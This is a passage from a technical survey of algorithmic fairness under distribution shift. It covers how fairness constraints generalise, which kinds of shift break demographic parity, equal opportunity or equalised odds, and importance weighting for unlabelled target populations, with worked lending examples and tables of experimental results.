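where p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares, n is the sample size, and κ is a limit on the information that the model retains about the features and groups in its training sample. The first factor is 4 for two equal groups and 21 when one group has a share of 5%. To keep the same bound with the smaller group, a developer would need about 28 times as much data. This is pessimistic for a single fixed model, since ten times as much data would already give the 5% group as many members as a 50% group had before.

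Some developers balance the groups during training instead. Laakom and colleagues drew half of every training batch from each group. With 2,500 training examples from COMPAS, this reduced one method's test gap between men and women from 0.026 to 0.003. With 250 examples, the gap fell only from 0.056 to 0.042, and another method's gap fell only from 0.136 to 0.126 with 2,500. These figures are gaps on test data, not differences between the test and training gaps, so part of the gain may come from a penalty that works better in training. Balanced batches also show the model the same few people from the smaller group more often, which adds no information about the rest of that group.

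### A small correction on fresh data

If flexibility causes the problem, a developer can use a flexible model for prediction and enforce the fairness constraint in a simpler, separate step, as Hardt and colleagues do by adjusting thresholds. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) shows that such a correction can greatly reduce accuracy if training has ignored fairness.

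In a version of their example, half of all people have a positive label. Group membership matches the label 95% of the time, and a single feature matches the label 90% of the time, independently of the group once the label is known. The most accurate classifier predicts from the group alone. A correction that uses only this prediction and the group can't distinguish between two members of the same group. To satisfy equalised odds, it must treat everybody alike, so its error is 50%. A classifier that used only the feature would satisfy equalised odds with an error of 10%.

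Woodworth and colleagues therefore split the data in half and enforce equalised odds twice:

1. On the first half, find the most accurate model whose measured gap is within a small tolerance.
2. On the second half, choose four probabilities of approval, one for each combination of the model's decision and the person's group. These should give the lowest error within another small tolerance.

The first step limits how much error the second step adds, because completely removing a gap of α adds at most α to the error. The second step makes the result reliable because it fits only four numbers. Its bound on the final gap doesn't depend on the model's complexity and shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nP), where P is the population share of the rarest combination of group and label. Woodworth and colleagues prove that without the second step, the gap can grow with the number of models that training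 can choose from. They note that the dependence on the rarest combination is unavoidable, since even checking a finished model for a gap requires enough people in each combination.

The method has practical drawbacks. Like threshold adjustment, the correction requires each person's group at decision time and may randomise its decisions. Doing the first step exactly is computationally intractable for almost any useful class of models. The procedure also relies on a property of equalised odds, that adjusting a few numbers is enough to repair any classifier. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) takes a related approach, adjusting only a network's last layer for fairness.

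### One dataset for the model, another for the multipliers

In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) extend the idea of Woodworth and colleagues to any constraint on an expected loss. They choose the Lagrange multipliers on a validation set, which is held-out source data not used to fit the model's parameters, just as developers often choose settings such as the learning rate. A model may have millions of parameters but only one multiplier per constraint, so the validation set is much harder to overfit than the training data.

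Their method is a version of the proxy-Lagrangian game in which the two players also have different data. With m constraints, it works as follows:

1. Split the source data at random into a training set and a validation set. Give accuracy and each of the constraints an equal weight, with the weights adding up to one.
2. Round the current weights to the nearest point on a fixed grid.
3. Fit the model that minimises the weighted sum of the error and the constraints' surrogate losses on the *training* set.
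4. Measure this model's true constraint values on the *validation* set.
5. Shift weight towards the constraints that the model violates, or back towards accuracy if it satisfies them all. Return to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the fitted models form a weighted random mixture, as in the original game. Shrinking can reduce the mixture to a few models.

Using a second dataset is not enough by itself. Cherepanova and colleagues also tried imposing their penalties on a validation set, and the differences between men and women on the X-ray test set were again larger than without a penalty. But they used the penalty to train the network itself, so millions of parameters could adapt to the validation images. In the method of Cotter and colleagues, those data affect the model only through the multipliers. (The penalties in the X-ray experiment also failed to reduce the disparity on the validation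 images themselves, so overfitting was not the only problem.)

### Why the model's complexity drops out

The proof relies on the grid in step 2. Each grid point determines one model, which step 3 fits using only the training set. The list of possible models is therefore fixed before the validation set is used, and the validation set is used only to choose from that list.

For a single model chosen in advance, a standard inequality limits how far the average loss on n examples is likely to be from the true average. To cover every model on the list and every constraint at once, the proof divides the permitted probability of failure among them, which costs only a logarithm of their number. The weights add up to one and so have m free dimensions, and a sufficiently fine grid has at most about (10B′/τ)^m points. With probability at least 1 − δ, every constraint value measured on the validation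 set is then within

B · √((m ln(10B′/τ) + ln(2m/δ)) / 2n)

of its true value. Here n is the size of the validation set, B is the range of a constraint's loss, B′ is the largest absolute value of any loss, and τ is the precision to which the algorithm solves the game.

With 4 constraints, B = B′ = 1, τ = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 validation examples, the numerator is 4 × 6.91 + 5.08 = 32.7. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives a slack of 0.040. Doubling the number of constraints would raise the slack to 0.055, while keeping 4 constraints and using four times as many validation examples would halve it to 0.020. Replacing a linear model with a network of a million parameters would not change the slack.

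A range of 1 is optimistic for fairness constraints, though, because an approved repayer counts as 1/p in a group's true positive rate, where p is the share of all applicants who belong to that group and would repay. If p is 0.3 in each of two groups, the loss has a range of 6.7 and the slack rises to about 0.29. If p is 0.05 in one group, the range exceeds 20 and the bound is almost uninformative. The actual sampling error is much smaller. With 3,000 repayers from each group, the standard deviation of a single model's measured gap is about 0.012. The bound shows what the error depends on, but a developer could rarely use it to certify a limit such as 0.1.

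The model's complexity still affects its accuracy, because the training set has to determine all of the model's parameters. The bound also guarantees only that the true violations are close to those on the validation set. For both to be near zero, some model must satisfy the constraints with a margin, and the two datasets must be large enough to preserve that margin.

Repeated use of the validation set weakens the protection too. A developer who runs the whole procedure with ten different settings and keeps the fairest result has used the validation data to choose the settings as well as the multipliers. Zamani and colleagues show how to account for this reuse under demographic parity. Every validation score, choice of settings or decision to stop that affects a later step reveals some information about the data, and these amounts add up in κ.

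### What the experiments found

The proofs cover two algorithms. The one above assumes that the model fitted in step 3 always comes close to the lowest possible weighted sum. The other is gradient-based and requires strongly convex losses, which rules out neural networks. For their experiments, Cotter and colleagues used simpler algorithms that update the parameters and the multipliers together in small steps. The guarantees do not apply to these algorithms because the parameters at each step depend on all the earlier multipliers, and therefore on the validation data, so there is no longer a fixed list of models.

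They compared two ways of using the same training data. The one-dataset version used all of it to fit both the parameters and the multipliers, while the two-dataset version used a random half for each. The table shows results on separate test data for the practical version of the proxy-Lagrangian algorithm, averaged over 100 random splits. The violation is measured on the worst constraint, so a negative value means the model satisfied them all.

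| Dataset and model | Constraints | Error, one dataset | Error, two datasets | Violation, one dataset | Violation, two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime, linear | False positive rates of 8 groups | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.022 | −0.008 |
| Business entity resolution, lattice | Mainly true positive rates, 16 countries | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| Adult, neural network | 80% rule, 4 groups | 0.156 | 0.169 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
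| COMPAS, neural network | True positive rates of 4 groups | 0.353 | 0.378 | 0.038 | 0.004 |

The second dataset made the biggest difference on COMPAS, where the network could memorise much of the training data. Trained without any constraint, the network had a violation of only 0.004 on the training data but 0.046 on the test data. With one dataset, the multipliers had almost nothing to correct, so the test violation barely improved. With a separate validation set, the disparity was visible and the multipliers could respond to it. Cotter and colleagues deliberately chose networks large enough to overfit these tasks, so the benefit may be smaller with a well-chosen model. In a separate test on simulated data, the benefit was greatest for the largest networks and smallest for linear models.

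Using two datasets instead of one gave no gain on business entity resolution, a Google task of deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same business. Neither version met the constraints even on the data used to set the multipliers, where the violations were 0.026 with one dataset and 0.040 with two, so overfitting was only part of the problem. The practical version of the ordinary Lagrangian algorithm gave a similar pattern across the four datasets.

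On the other three datasets, fairness improved but error rose by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. Some of this increase comes from actually meeting the constraint, and some from fitting the parameters to half as much data. The experiments do not separate the two effects. They also do not include the obvious alternative of training on all the data with a slightly stricter limit.

### A margin for chance

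Xue and colleagues work out how much stricter the limit should be. A fixed safety margin that covers every possible model would be larger than most models need. Their margin instead depends on how much the constraint's loss varies for the model in question. If ĝ(θ) is the average constraint value on the training sample and σ̂(θ) its standard deviation across examples, they require approximately

ĝ(θ) + z · σ̂(θ)/√n ≤ 0

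where z comes from the normal distribution: 1.645 for a 95% chance that the constraint holds in the population, and 0 for the usual 50%.

For the two-band lender, with 1,000 repayers from each group and true positive rates near 0.667, the measured gap has a standard deviation of 0.021. The margin for 95% confidence is 0.035, so a lender that wants a true gap of at most 0.1 should train to a measured gap of 0.065. With 50 repayers from each group, the margin is 0.155, so even a measured gap of zero would not give 95% confidence that the true gap is at most 0.1.

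Adding this margin directly makes the optimisation harder, because the constraint may no longer be convex. Xue and colleagues get nearly the same effect by requiring the constraint to hold on every reweighting of the training sample within a small distance of the original weights. This distance shrinks as the sample grows. The worst reweighting puts more weight on the examples that push the constraint towards violation. A standard reformulation replaces the search for this worst case with two extra variables. The algorithm then alternates between two steps, first minimising over the model and these variables, then updating the Lagrange multiplier. For rates without gradients, it uses a surrogate loss in the first step and the true rate in the second.

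In tests on the Adult dataset, using logistic regression and a limit on the demographic parity gap between men and women, ordinary constrained training met the limit on test data in about half of 100 repetitions. With the new method, the frequency matched the chosen probability, which ranged from 60% to 95%. Switching from ordinary constrained training to the new method at 95% increased the error rate by about 2%.

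Unlike the two-dataset method, this one lets the developer choose the probability of success, and it fits the model to all the data. But the theory requires smooth losses, a unique best model and a sample that is large relative to the number of parameters. It does not cover a network that memorises its training set, where both the measured gap and its apparent variation can be misleadingly small. Margins also need to be larger when there are several constraints, because two independent constraints that each hold with probability 95% both hold only about 90% of the time.

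### If the validation data came from the target

All these guarantees assume that the validation and test data come from the same distribution. In the two-band example, testing on a million held-out source applicants would confirm that the gap in true positive rates is zero in the source, but the gap is 0.333 in the target.

Suppose the lender drew its validation set from the target instead. The two-dataset bound would still hold, because its proof requires only a list of models fixed in advance and validation data from the population where the constraint should hold. The violations measured in step 4 would then be close to the true violations in the target, but they could still be large. In the source, every rule based only on the band gives the two groups equal true positive rates, so all of these rules have the same fairness penalty on the training set, and raising the multiplier would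 not change which of them the model player chooses. The lender would detect the violation, but the algorithm could not correct it unless the training data also showed the disparity, either because they included target applicants or because the lender reweighted the source data to resemble the target.

Which labels the lender needs depends on the fairness criterion. For demographic parity, the target validation set needs only inputs and group membership, not outcomes. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) gives a comparable result for models that predict a number, such as a loan amount. Its method adjusts a trained model using a separate sample without outcomes, and the bound on the remaining violation depends on the size of that sample, not on the quality of the model.

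Equal opportunity also requires the lender to know which target applicants would repay, including those its current model would reject. Repayment records cover only approved loans, so the lender would have to approve a random sample of applicants in the new market and wait for their loans to come due.

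## Which kinds of shift break which fairness criteria?

Once a lender stops adjusting its classifier, the true fairness gaps can change only if the applicants or their behaviour change. The effect on each gap depends on whom the criterion averages over. Demographic parity averages the classifier's decisions over everyone in a group, so its gap cannot change if the distribution of inputs within each group, P(X | A), stays the same. Equalised odds averages separately over the repayers and the defaulters in each group, so its gap cannot change if P(X | Y, A) stays the same. For equal opportunity, it is enough that P(X | Y, A) stays the same for the repayers.

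*Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses causal diagrams to find conditions of this kind. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because the gap between groups also stays the same when a shift changes both groups' rates by the same amount.

### When only group sizes change

Demographic shift does not change P(X, Y | A), so the rates within each group stay the same, and so do all three gaps. Chen and colleagues prove this for any measure that compares outcomes between groups and ignores the groups' sizes.

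The result applies only to the groups that the criterion compares. If a bank compares men with women, and the men in a new market are younger, the distribution of inputs among men has changed, so the gap between men and women can change too.

A constraint that compares each group with the overall rate can also fail when the groups' shares of repayers change. The Adult experiment, for example, requires each group's true positive rate to be at least 95% of the overall one. If a lender's true positive rate is 0.80 for group A and 0.74 for group B, and each group supplies half of the repayers, the overall rate is 0.77 and the minimum is 0.73, so group B passes. If group A instead supplies 90% of the repayers, the overall rate is 0.794 and the minimum is 0.754, so group B fails, even though the lender treats applicants the same way as before.

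### Covariate shift and changes in the label rule

Covariate shift can break both demographic parity and equal opportunity. It changes how many applicants have each set of features, and both the approval rate and the true positive rate depend on those numbers. In the two-band lender example, both criteria failed when group B's share of high-band applicants fell.

If the label rule changes but the inputs stay the same, the lender approves the same share of each group as before, so demographic parity still holds. However, different people would now repay. In the original two-band market, suppose that 60% of group B's low-band applicants would repay instead of 40%. Of 1,000 group B applicants, the lender still approves 500, of whom 400 repay, but 700 would now repay if approved. The group's true positive rate falls from 0.667 to 0.571 because the lender rejects more people who would have repaid.

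Errors in the training labels also affect some fairness criteria more than others, because the recorded label then follows a different rule from the true one. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) analysed classifiers trained under a fairness constraint on data in which earlier decision-makers had mislabelled people or mismeasured the features of a disadvantaged group. The classifiers could still meet demographic parity despite some of these errors, but they significantly violated equalised odds.

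### Prior-probability shift within groups

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies a shift in which the share of positive labels (the prevalence) changes by different amounts in different groups, while P(X | Y, A) stays fixed. For example, a factory closure might make loan default more common in the group that supplied most of the workers.

Any classifier's equalised-odds gap is the same in the source and the target, so a gap of 0.04 stays at 0.04. The classifier's decision depends only on X and A, and the repayers in a group have the same distribution of X in both, so they are approved at the same rate. The same reasoning applies to defaulters. Chen and colleagues pointed out this invariance in 2022. Asiaee and Aryan add an exact account of when demographic parity still holds in the target, and a method for restoring it.

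Demographic parity can drift because a group's approval rate mixes its two error-related rates in proportions set by the prevalence:

approval rate = TPR × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose that TPR is 0.8, FPR is 0.2 and prevalence is 0.5 in both groups. Out of 1,000 applicants from either group, the lender approves 400 of the 500 repayers and 100 of the 500 defaulters, a rate of 0.50. Then group B's prevalence falls to 0.3. The lender approves 240 of its 300 repayers and 140 of its 700 defaulters, so the rate drops to 0.38. Equalised odds still holds, but demographic parity now has a gap of 0.12, and the ratio of 0.76 fails the four-fifths rule. Predictive parity fails as well, because 80% of approved applicants repay in group A and only 63% in group B.

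Rearranging the formula gives FPR + prevalence × (TPR − FPR), so the approval rate changes by the change in prevalence times TPR − FPR. The approval rate of a more accurate classifier therefore changes more. A perfect classifier's approval rate would fall by as much as the prevalence, giving a gap of 0.20, while the rate of a classifier that approved people at random would not change.

It also follows that demographic parity can hold both before and after the shift only if

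(change in A's prevalence) × (TPR − FPR in A) = (change in B's prevalence) × (TPR − FPR in B)

If the error rates are the same in both groups, the groups' prevalences must change by the same number of percentage points for approval rates to stay equal. Equal proportional changes are not enough in general, although a remark in the paper suggests that they are. Suppose group A has a prevalence of 0.4 and an FPR of 0.2, group B has a prevalence of 0.2 and an FPR of 0.35, and both have a TPR of 0.8. The lender approves 44% of each group. If both prevalences halve, it approves 32% of group A and 39.5% of group B.

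In Asiaee and Aryan's simulations, the equalised-odds gap stayed near 0.03 at every level of shift, while the demographic parity gap grew from almost zero to more than 0.2, close to the formula's prediction. They built the simulated data to satisfy their assumption, so the results confirm the algebra but don't show that real shifts take this form.

The assumption that P(X | Y, A) stays fixed is easy to violate. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, prove a parallel result for the internal features that a network computes from its inputs. If those features have the same distribution in every group among people with the same label, they still do after prevalences change. One of their examples is a disease that becomes more common in one group because doctors adopt diagnostic criteria that fit the group better. But if the new criteria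 also admit milder cases, the group's positive cases will look different from before, so P(X | Y, A) changes and equalised odds is no longer guaranteed.

### Restoring demographic parity on the target

A developer who has to meet demographic parity must adapt the model. Asiaee and Aryan's method needs labelled source data and, from the target, only inputs and group membership:

1. Fit a model on the source that gives well-calibrated probabilities of a positive label, and record each group's prevalence.
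2. Estimate each group's target prevalence. One way is to solve the approval-rate formula for it. In the example, an observed approval rate of 0.38 gives (0.38 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3.
3. Correct the probabilities. Within each group, multiply everyone's odds of a positive label by the target odds divided by the source odds. When prevalence falls from 0.5 to 0.3, this factor is 0.43, and a probability of 0.60 becomes 0.39.
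4. For each of a range of approval rates, find the threshold in each group that approves that share of its target members.
5. Keep the approval rate with the lowest estimated error. The estimate combines the TPR and FPR measured on the source with the target prevalences from step 2.

The table shows results on simulated data in which the two groups' prevalences, 0.3 and 0.5, swapped places. The equalised-odds gap is the sum of the differences in TPR and FPR.

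| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.7% | 0.106 | 0.029 |
| Equal approval rates, no correction | 81.0% | 0.023 | 0.149 |
| Full method | 81.0% | 0.020 | 0.152 |
| Thresholds tuned on labelled target data | 81.8% | 0.037 | 0.104 |

The correction in step 3 made almost no difference to parity. It multiplies everyone's odds within a group by the same factor, so their ranking does not change and the lender approves the same people at a given approval rate. The correction is useful for predicting errors, and therefore for choosing the approval rate, before outcomes are available.

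Restoring demographic parity also broke equalised odds, which had still held after the shift. Some conflict is unavoidable when prevalences differ. Parikh and colleagues cite a theorem that under demographic parity the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their prevalences. If the prevalences are 0.5 and 0.3, the error rates must add up to at least 0.2, however informative the features are.

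Asiaee and Aryan created the shift by resampling the Adult dataset, with men and women as the groups. In a moderate shift, the method cut the demographic parity gap from 0.189 to 0.013, while accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. When the groups' prevalences were closer together, the gap fell from 0.149 to 0.004, and accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. The original model had no fairness constraint, so part of each gap would have existed without any shift. The paper describes tests on COMPAS and on MEPS, where the prevalences actually changed between years, but reports no figures for either dataset.

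### How far can a gap move?

A developer may not know how the target will differ but may be able to limit the size of the change. Chen and colleagues work out the worst case. For prior-probability shift, with the gap measured as the difference between two groups' approval rates,

target gap ≤ source gap + B_a · |TPR_a − FPR_a| + B_b · |TPR_b − FPR_b|

where B_a and B_b are the largest changes in prevalence that the developer considers possible in groups a and b. If only group B's prevalence can change, by up to 0.2, the bound in the example is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, exactly the gap that appeared. If both groups' prevalences can change by 0.2, the bound doubles to 0.24. The gap gets that large only if they move in opposite directions, and the bound takes no account of direction.

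For covariate shift, the bound uses each group's importance weights, ω, which are the target density of the inputs within the group divided by their source density:

target gap ≤ source gap + √(β_a(1 − β_a) · Var(ω_a)) + √(β_b(1 − β_b) · Var(ω_b))

Here β is a group's approval rate in the source. The possible movement is greatest when the lender approves half of a group. In the two-band example, group B's weights are 0.4 for the high band and 1.6 for the low band, with a variance of 0.36, so the bound is √(0.25 × 0.36) = 0.3, which again equals the actual gap. With richer features the bound is usually loose, because it allows for the worst case, in which the weights differ only between approved and rejected applicants.

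Equal opportunity has no such simple formula under covariate shift. The developer has to find the lowest and highest true positive rates that each group could have, then take the largest possible difference between groups. If the high band could hold anywhere from 40% to 60% of each group, the two-band lender's true positive rates would lie between 0.571 and 0.75, and the gap could be at most 0.179.

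Chen and colleagues compared these bounds with real changes in their 1.6 million census income records, with sex as the sensitive attribute. A statistical test suggested that differences between states were mostly in the inputs, while changes within a state from 2014 to 2018 were mostly in the label. Neither the covariate-shift assumption nor the prior-probability-shift assumption held exactly. Over time, the prior-probability bound overestimated the change in demographic parity but had the right order of magnitude. Between states, the covariate-shift bound for demographic parity was useful only for some approval thresholds.

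### Does a fairness constraint help under subpopulation shift?

Even when a shift doesn't change the gaps between groups, it can change whether a fairness constraint reduces accuracy. *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) examines changes in group shares that don't affect any model's average loss within each group. It begins with risk parity, which requires equal average losses across groups.

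Suppose that an unconstrained model has an error rate of 10% for the majority and 30% for the minority, while the best model with equal error rates has 18% for both. If the majority makes up 90% of the source, the unconstrained model has the lower overall error there, at 12% compared with 18%. The two models tie where the majority's share is (0.30 − 0.18) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 60%, so the constrained model is more accurate only in a target where the majority's share is below 60%.

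Maity and colleagues then extend the analysis to a constraint like equalised odds, which compares losses among people with the same label. Training with it on the source recovers the most accurate model for the target if two conditions hold:

- the most accurate target model satisfies the constraint
- the shift changes the mix of groups within each label but not the overall frequency of the labels

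The mix of groups can then change by any amount. The first condition alone is not enough. If the shift takes another form, enforcing fairness on the source can make the model less accurate on the target, even though the best target model is fair.

One test on COMPAS kept the label frequencies unchanged but gave four groups, defined by race and gender, equal shares of the target data. A tight equalised-odds constraint raised accuracy on the target from 63.4% to 65.2% and lowered it on held-out source data from 66.8% to 66.0%. The target was designed to meet the second condition, so the gain shows what the constraint can do in favourable circumstances.

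### Medical models and mixed shifts

Real shifts are seldom this simple. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) test which parts of the data have changed. They draw a causal diagram of the sensitive attributes, inputs and label, and add a node for the environment (source or target). An arrow from the environment to a variable means that the variable's distribution differs between source and target even when its causes are the same. To test for an arrow, they reweight both datasets so that the causes match, then compare the variable's average in each. This requires some labelled target data.

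Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to identify skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 cases from a US teledermatology service, and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted a case as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three predictions. On held-out US cases, accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. In Colombia the difference was 12.86 points, with 82% accuracy for people aged 18 to 29 and 69% for those aged 65 and over.

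The tests found that the Colombian patients were older, that some conditions were more or less common among people of the same age and sex, and that the images differed even among people with the same condition, age and sex. None of the assumptions that would preserve a fairness gap held.

The other model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. Its source data came from a hospital's general units and its target data from the same hospital's cardiac units, where patients differed in age, sex, existing illnesses and treatments. Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the predictions to satisfy equalised odds between age groups. This reduced the gap to almost nothing in the source but raised it from 0.05 to 0.16 in the target. A similar adjustment for demographic parity gave no improvement in the target.

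The exact results apply to a mixture of shifts only if every shift in it leaves the relevant distribution unchanged. If group sizes and prevalences change together, for example, P(X | Y, A) stays fixed and equalised odds still holds. But if new equipment also changes the recorded features of patients with the same disease, equalised odds is no longer guaranteed. A developer also cannot simply add Chen and colleagues' two bounds, because the second would have to start from an intermediate distribution that nobody has observed. Of the 26 papers that *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* classifies, 11 address covariate shift alone and only seven address mixtures.

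With few target cases, a test for shift can miss a real change, and the causal diagram it relies on is an assumption. Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommend using their tests to find problems, not to certify that a distribution is stable.

Updating a model for accuracy does not reliably restore fairness. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) followed models that predicted complications after surgery in 1.74 million cases from US veterans' hospitals. Fairness gaps between races and sexes drifted over the decade after training, whether or not the researchers updated the models. Updates closed some of the drifting gaps and widened others. In a simulated flu-diagnosis task, Singh and colleagues found that adapting a model to the shift kept its accuracy stable but increased its violations of equalised odds.

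The table lists what happens to each criterion when a fixed classifier satisfies it in the source population.

| Shift | What stays fixed | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group sizes only | P(X, Y \| A) | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Covariate shift | P(Y \| X, A) | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Prior-probability shift within groups | P(X \| Y, A) | Can fail, unless the changes in prevalence balance | Holds | Holds |
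| Label rule changes, inputs do not | P(X \| A) | Holds | Can fail | Can fail |
| Mixture | Depends on the parts | Depends: holds if P(X \| A) is unchanged | Depends: holds if P(X \| Y=1, A) is unchanged | Depends: holds if P(X \| Y, A) is unchanged |

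## How can fairness be enforced on a target population without labels?

A lender in a new market has applications but no repayment records yet. If the shift is a covariate shift, the relationship between applicants' features and repayment is unchanged, so the lender can use its old records and the new applicants' features to estimate true and false positive rates. This requires labelled source data, unlabelled target data and each person's group in both. The lender can impose demographic parity on the target applicants directly, without estimating these rates.

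### Weighting the source data

Importance weighting makes the source sample stand in for the target by counting some people more than others. A person's weight ω(x, a) is the target density of their features and group divided by the source density. For any quantity h that depends on the features, group and label,

target average of h(X, A, Y) = source average of ω(X, A) · h(X, A, Y)

The equation holds under covariate shift if every kind of applicant in the target also occurs in the source. For example, if only the new market has applicants with no credit history, reweighting the old market's data cannot make up for the missing labels.

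In the two-band example, group B's weights are 0.4 in the high band and 1.6 in the low band, and group A's are all 1. Among 1,000 source applicants from group B, the 400 repayers in the high band count as 160 and the 200 in the low band count as 320. If the lender approves only the high band, the weighted true positive rate is 160/480 = 0.333, the same as in the target population.

To train a fair model without any target labels, the lender multiplies each person's contribution to both the loss and the fairness constraint by that person's weight. The weighted source data then match the target market, so training with Lagrange multipliers again produces the random mixture of two rules with a gap of 0.1.

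The fairness constraint has to be weighted as well as the loss. A lender that weighted only the loss would find no violation, because the two groups' true positive rates are equal in the unweighted source data. Singh and colleagues weight only the loss, but they first look for a set of features that gives the fairness constraint the same value in source and target. The two-band lender has no such set, because its only useful feature is the band.

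### Learning the weights from a classifier

The lender rarely knows the two densities, so it has to estimate their ratio. A common way is to train a second classifier that predicts whether a person comes from the source or the target. If s(x, a) is the predicted probability of the target, and the samples contain n_S and n_T people,

ω(x, a) = s(x, a) / (1 − s(x, a)) × n_S / n_T

Suppose the lender pools 1,000 source and 1,000 target applicants from group B. The high band contains 500 source applicants and 200 target applicants, so the odds that an applicant in that band comes from the target are 200/500 = 0.4. In the low band, the odds are 800/500 = 1.6. These odds are group B's true weights, and the classifier finds them without using repayment records.

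With many features, the classifier's probabilities have to be accurate, which is harder than telling the two samples apart. The largest weights are the most sensitive to errors in these probabilities. With samples of equal size, a probability of 0.98 gives a weight of 49 and a probability of 0.99 gives 99, so an error of one percentage point roughly doubles a person's influence. Two established alternatives, KLIEP and LSIF, fit the weight function directly, without a classifier.

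*Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (Adil and Błasiok, 2025) gave the first complete guarantee for weights from logistic regression. The guarantee covers estimating a target average to within an error of ε, and assumes that source and target belong to the same exponential family, a class that includes the normal, gamma and Poisson distributions. The method discards source examples whose estimated weight exceeds a threshold. The number of examples that suffices grows in proportion to 1/ε⁸, so halving the permitted error multiplies it by 256. It grows only as 1/ε² when sufficiently accurate weights are already available, which means that most of the examples in this analysis are used to learn the weights.

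### How much data is left after weighting

Even perfect weights have a price, because an average that relies heavily on a few people is noisy. The effective sample size expresses this as the number of unweighted examples that would give about the same precision:

n_eff = (Σω)² / Σω² ≈ n / (average of ω²)

The approximation relies on the weights averaging 1 in the source. For group B, the average squared weight is (0.4² + 1.6²)/2 = 1.36, so n_eff is 0.735n, and 1,000 applicants give an effective sample size of 735. The approximation is a rule of thumb because it treats the weights as unrelated to the quantity the lender is averaging.

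The loss can be far greater with continuous features. If a feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both populations, and the means are d apart, the average squared weight is exp(d²).

| Distance between means, d | Average squared weight | Value of 10,000 source examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 7,788 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 3,679 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 183 |
| 3 | 8,103 | about 1 |

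Small shifts in many features add up. If 20 independent features each move by half a standard deviation, d² is 20 × 0.25 = 5, and the effective sample size of the 10,000 examples falls to 67. A fairness constraint is harder to estimate than the overall loss, because each true positive rate uses only one group's repayers. If group B had 500 repayers and their features moved by d = 2, their effective sample size would be about nine.

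Rezaei and colleagues criticise importance weighting on related grounds, but one of their arguments is wrong. They point out that a finite sample gives a bounded error only if the average squared weight is finite, and add that two normal distributions with equal variances and slightly different means violate this condition. In that case the average squared weight is exp(d²), where d is the difference in means divided by the shared standard deviation, and this is finite for every d. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show for the same case that only the largest possible weight is infinite. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) explains that the huge weights occur only at values that are very improbable in both populations. For normal distributions, the average squared weight becomes infinite only when the source's standard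 deviation is at most 0.71 times the target's.

Cortes and colleagues prove that weighted learning succeeds whenever the weights are known and their average square is finite, although the guaranteed error may shrink more slowly than usual as the sample grows. Weighting can therefore work in principle in the normal example, but the table shows why it can still be useless in practice. Weighting does worse when the source is narrower than the target. In an experiment where the source's standard deviation was 0.3 times the target's, weighted training on 5,000 examples still had an error close to 50%, whereas at a ratio of 0.75 it learned the task fairly quickly.

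Developers often cap the largest weights to reduce the noise. In the same experiment at the 0.75 ratio, capping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the results worse. Replacing each weight with the average of similar weights worked better. Much of the theory also assumes that the weights are bounded or known exactly, as *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes before addressing the case where neither is true.

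Another remedy is to move all the weights part of the way back towards 1. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, analyse this for the case where only the group shares shift. If a minority makes up 10% of the source and 30% of the target, its members have a weight of 3 and n_eff is 0.69n. Training for a minority share of 20% instead lowers their weight to 2 and raises n_eff to 0.9n, but the weighted training data then no longer fully match the target population. They prove that an intermediate share minimises their bound on the target loss in any finite sample, and that the best share approaches the target share as the sample grows.

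Their result concerns accuracy, so a lender should be careful about applying it to a fairness constraint under covariate shift. Moving group B's weights halfway to 1 gives 0.7 and 1.3 in the two bands. The weighted true positive rate is then 280/540 = 0.52, while the actual rate in the target population is 0.333. The estimate is less noisy, but it understates the gap by more than half.

### A game against invented labels

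Rezaei and colleagues avoid weighting the source losses. They measure the loss on the target applicants themselves and let an imaginary adversary assign the missing labels. The predictor chooses p(x, a), its probability that an applicant will repay. The adversary chooses q(x, a), the probability that it treats as the truth, and picks the values that are worst for the predictor. Two constraints keep q realistic:

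- On the source, q must reproduce averages from the labelled data. For example, the average of income multiplied by repayment must be the same under q as in the records.
- On the target, the share of all applicants who belong to group a and would repay must match an estimate, g_a, and likewise for group b.

The predictor minimises, and the adversary maximises,

log loss on the target + μ · (TPR_a − TPR_b)

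The log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the label that occurs. The true positive rates (TPR) are calculated on the target population, assuming that the adversary's labels are correct and that the predictor approves each applicant with probability p. The penalty weight μ can be positive or negative, depending on which group has the advantage. If the real label rule satisfies the adversary's constraints, the predictor does at least as well on this combined objective with the real labels as it does in the game.

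At the solution, p satisfies

ln(p / (1 − p)) = r(x, a) · θ·x + λ_a + μ f_a p

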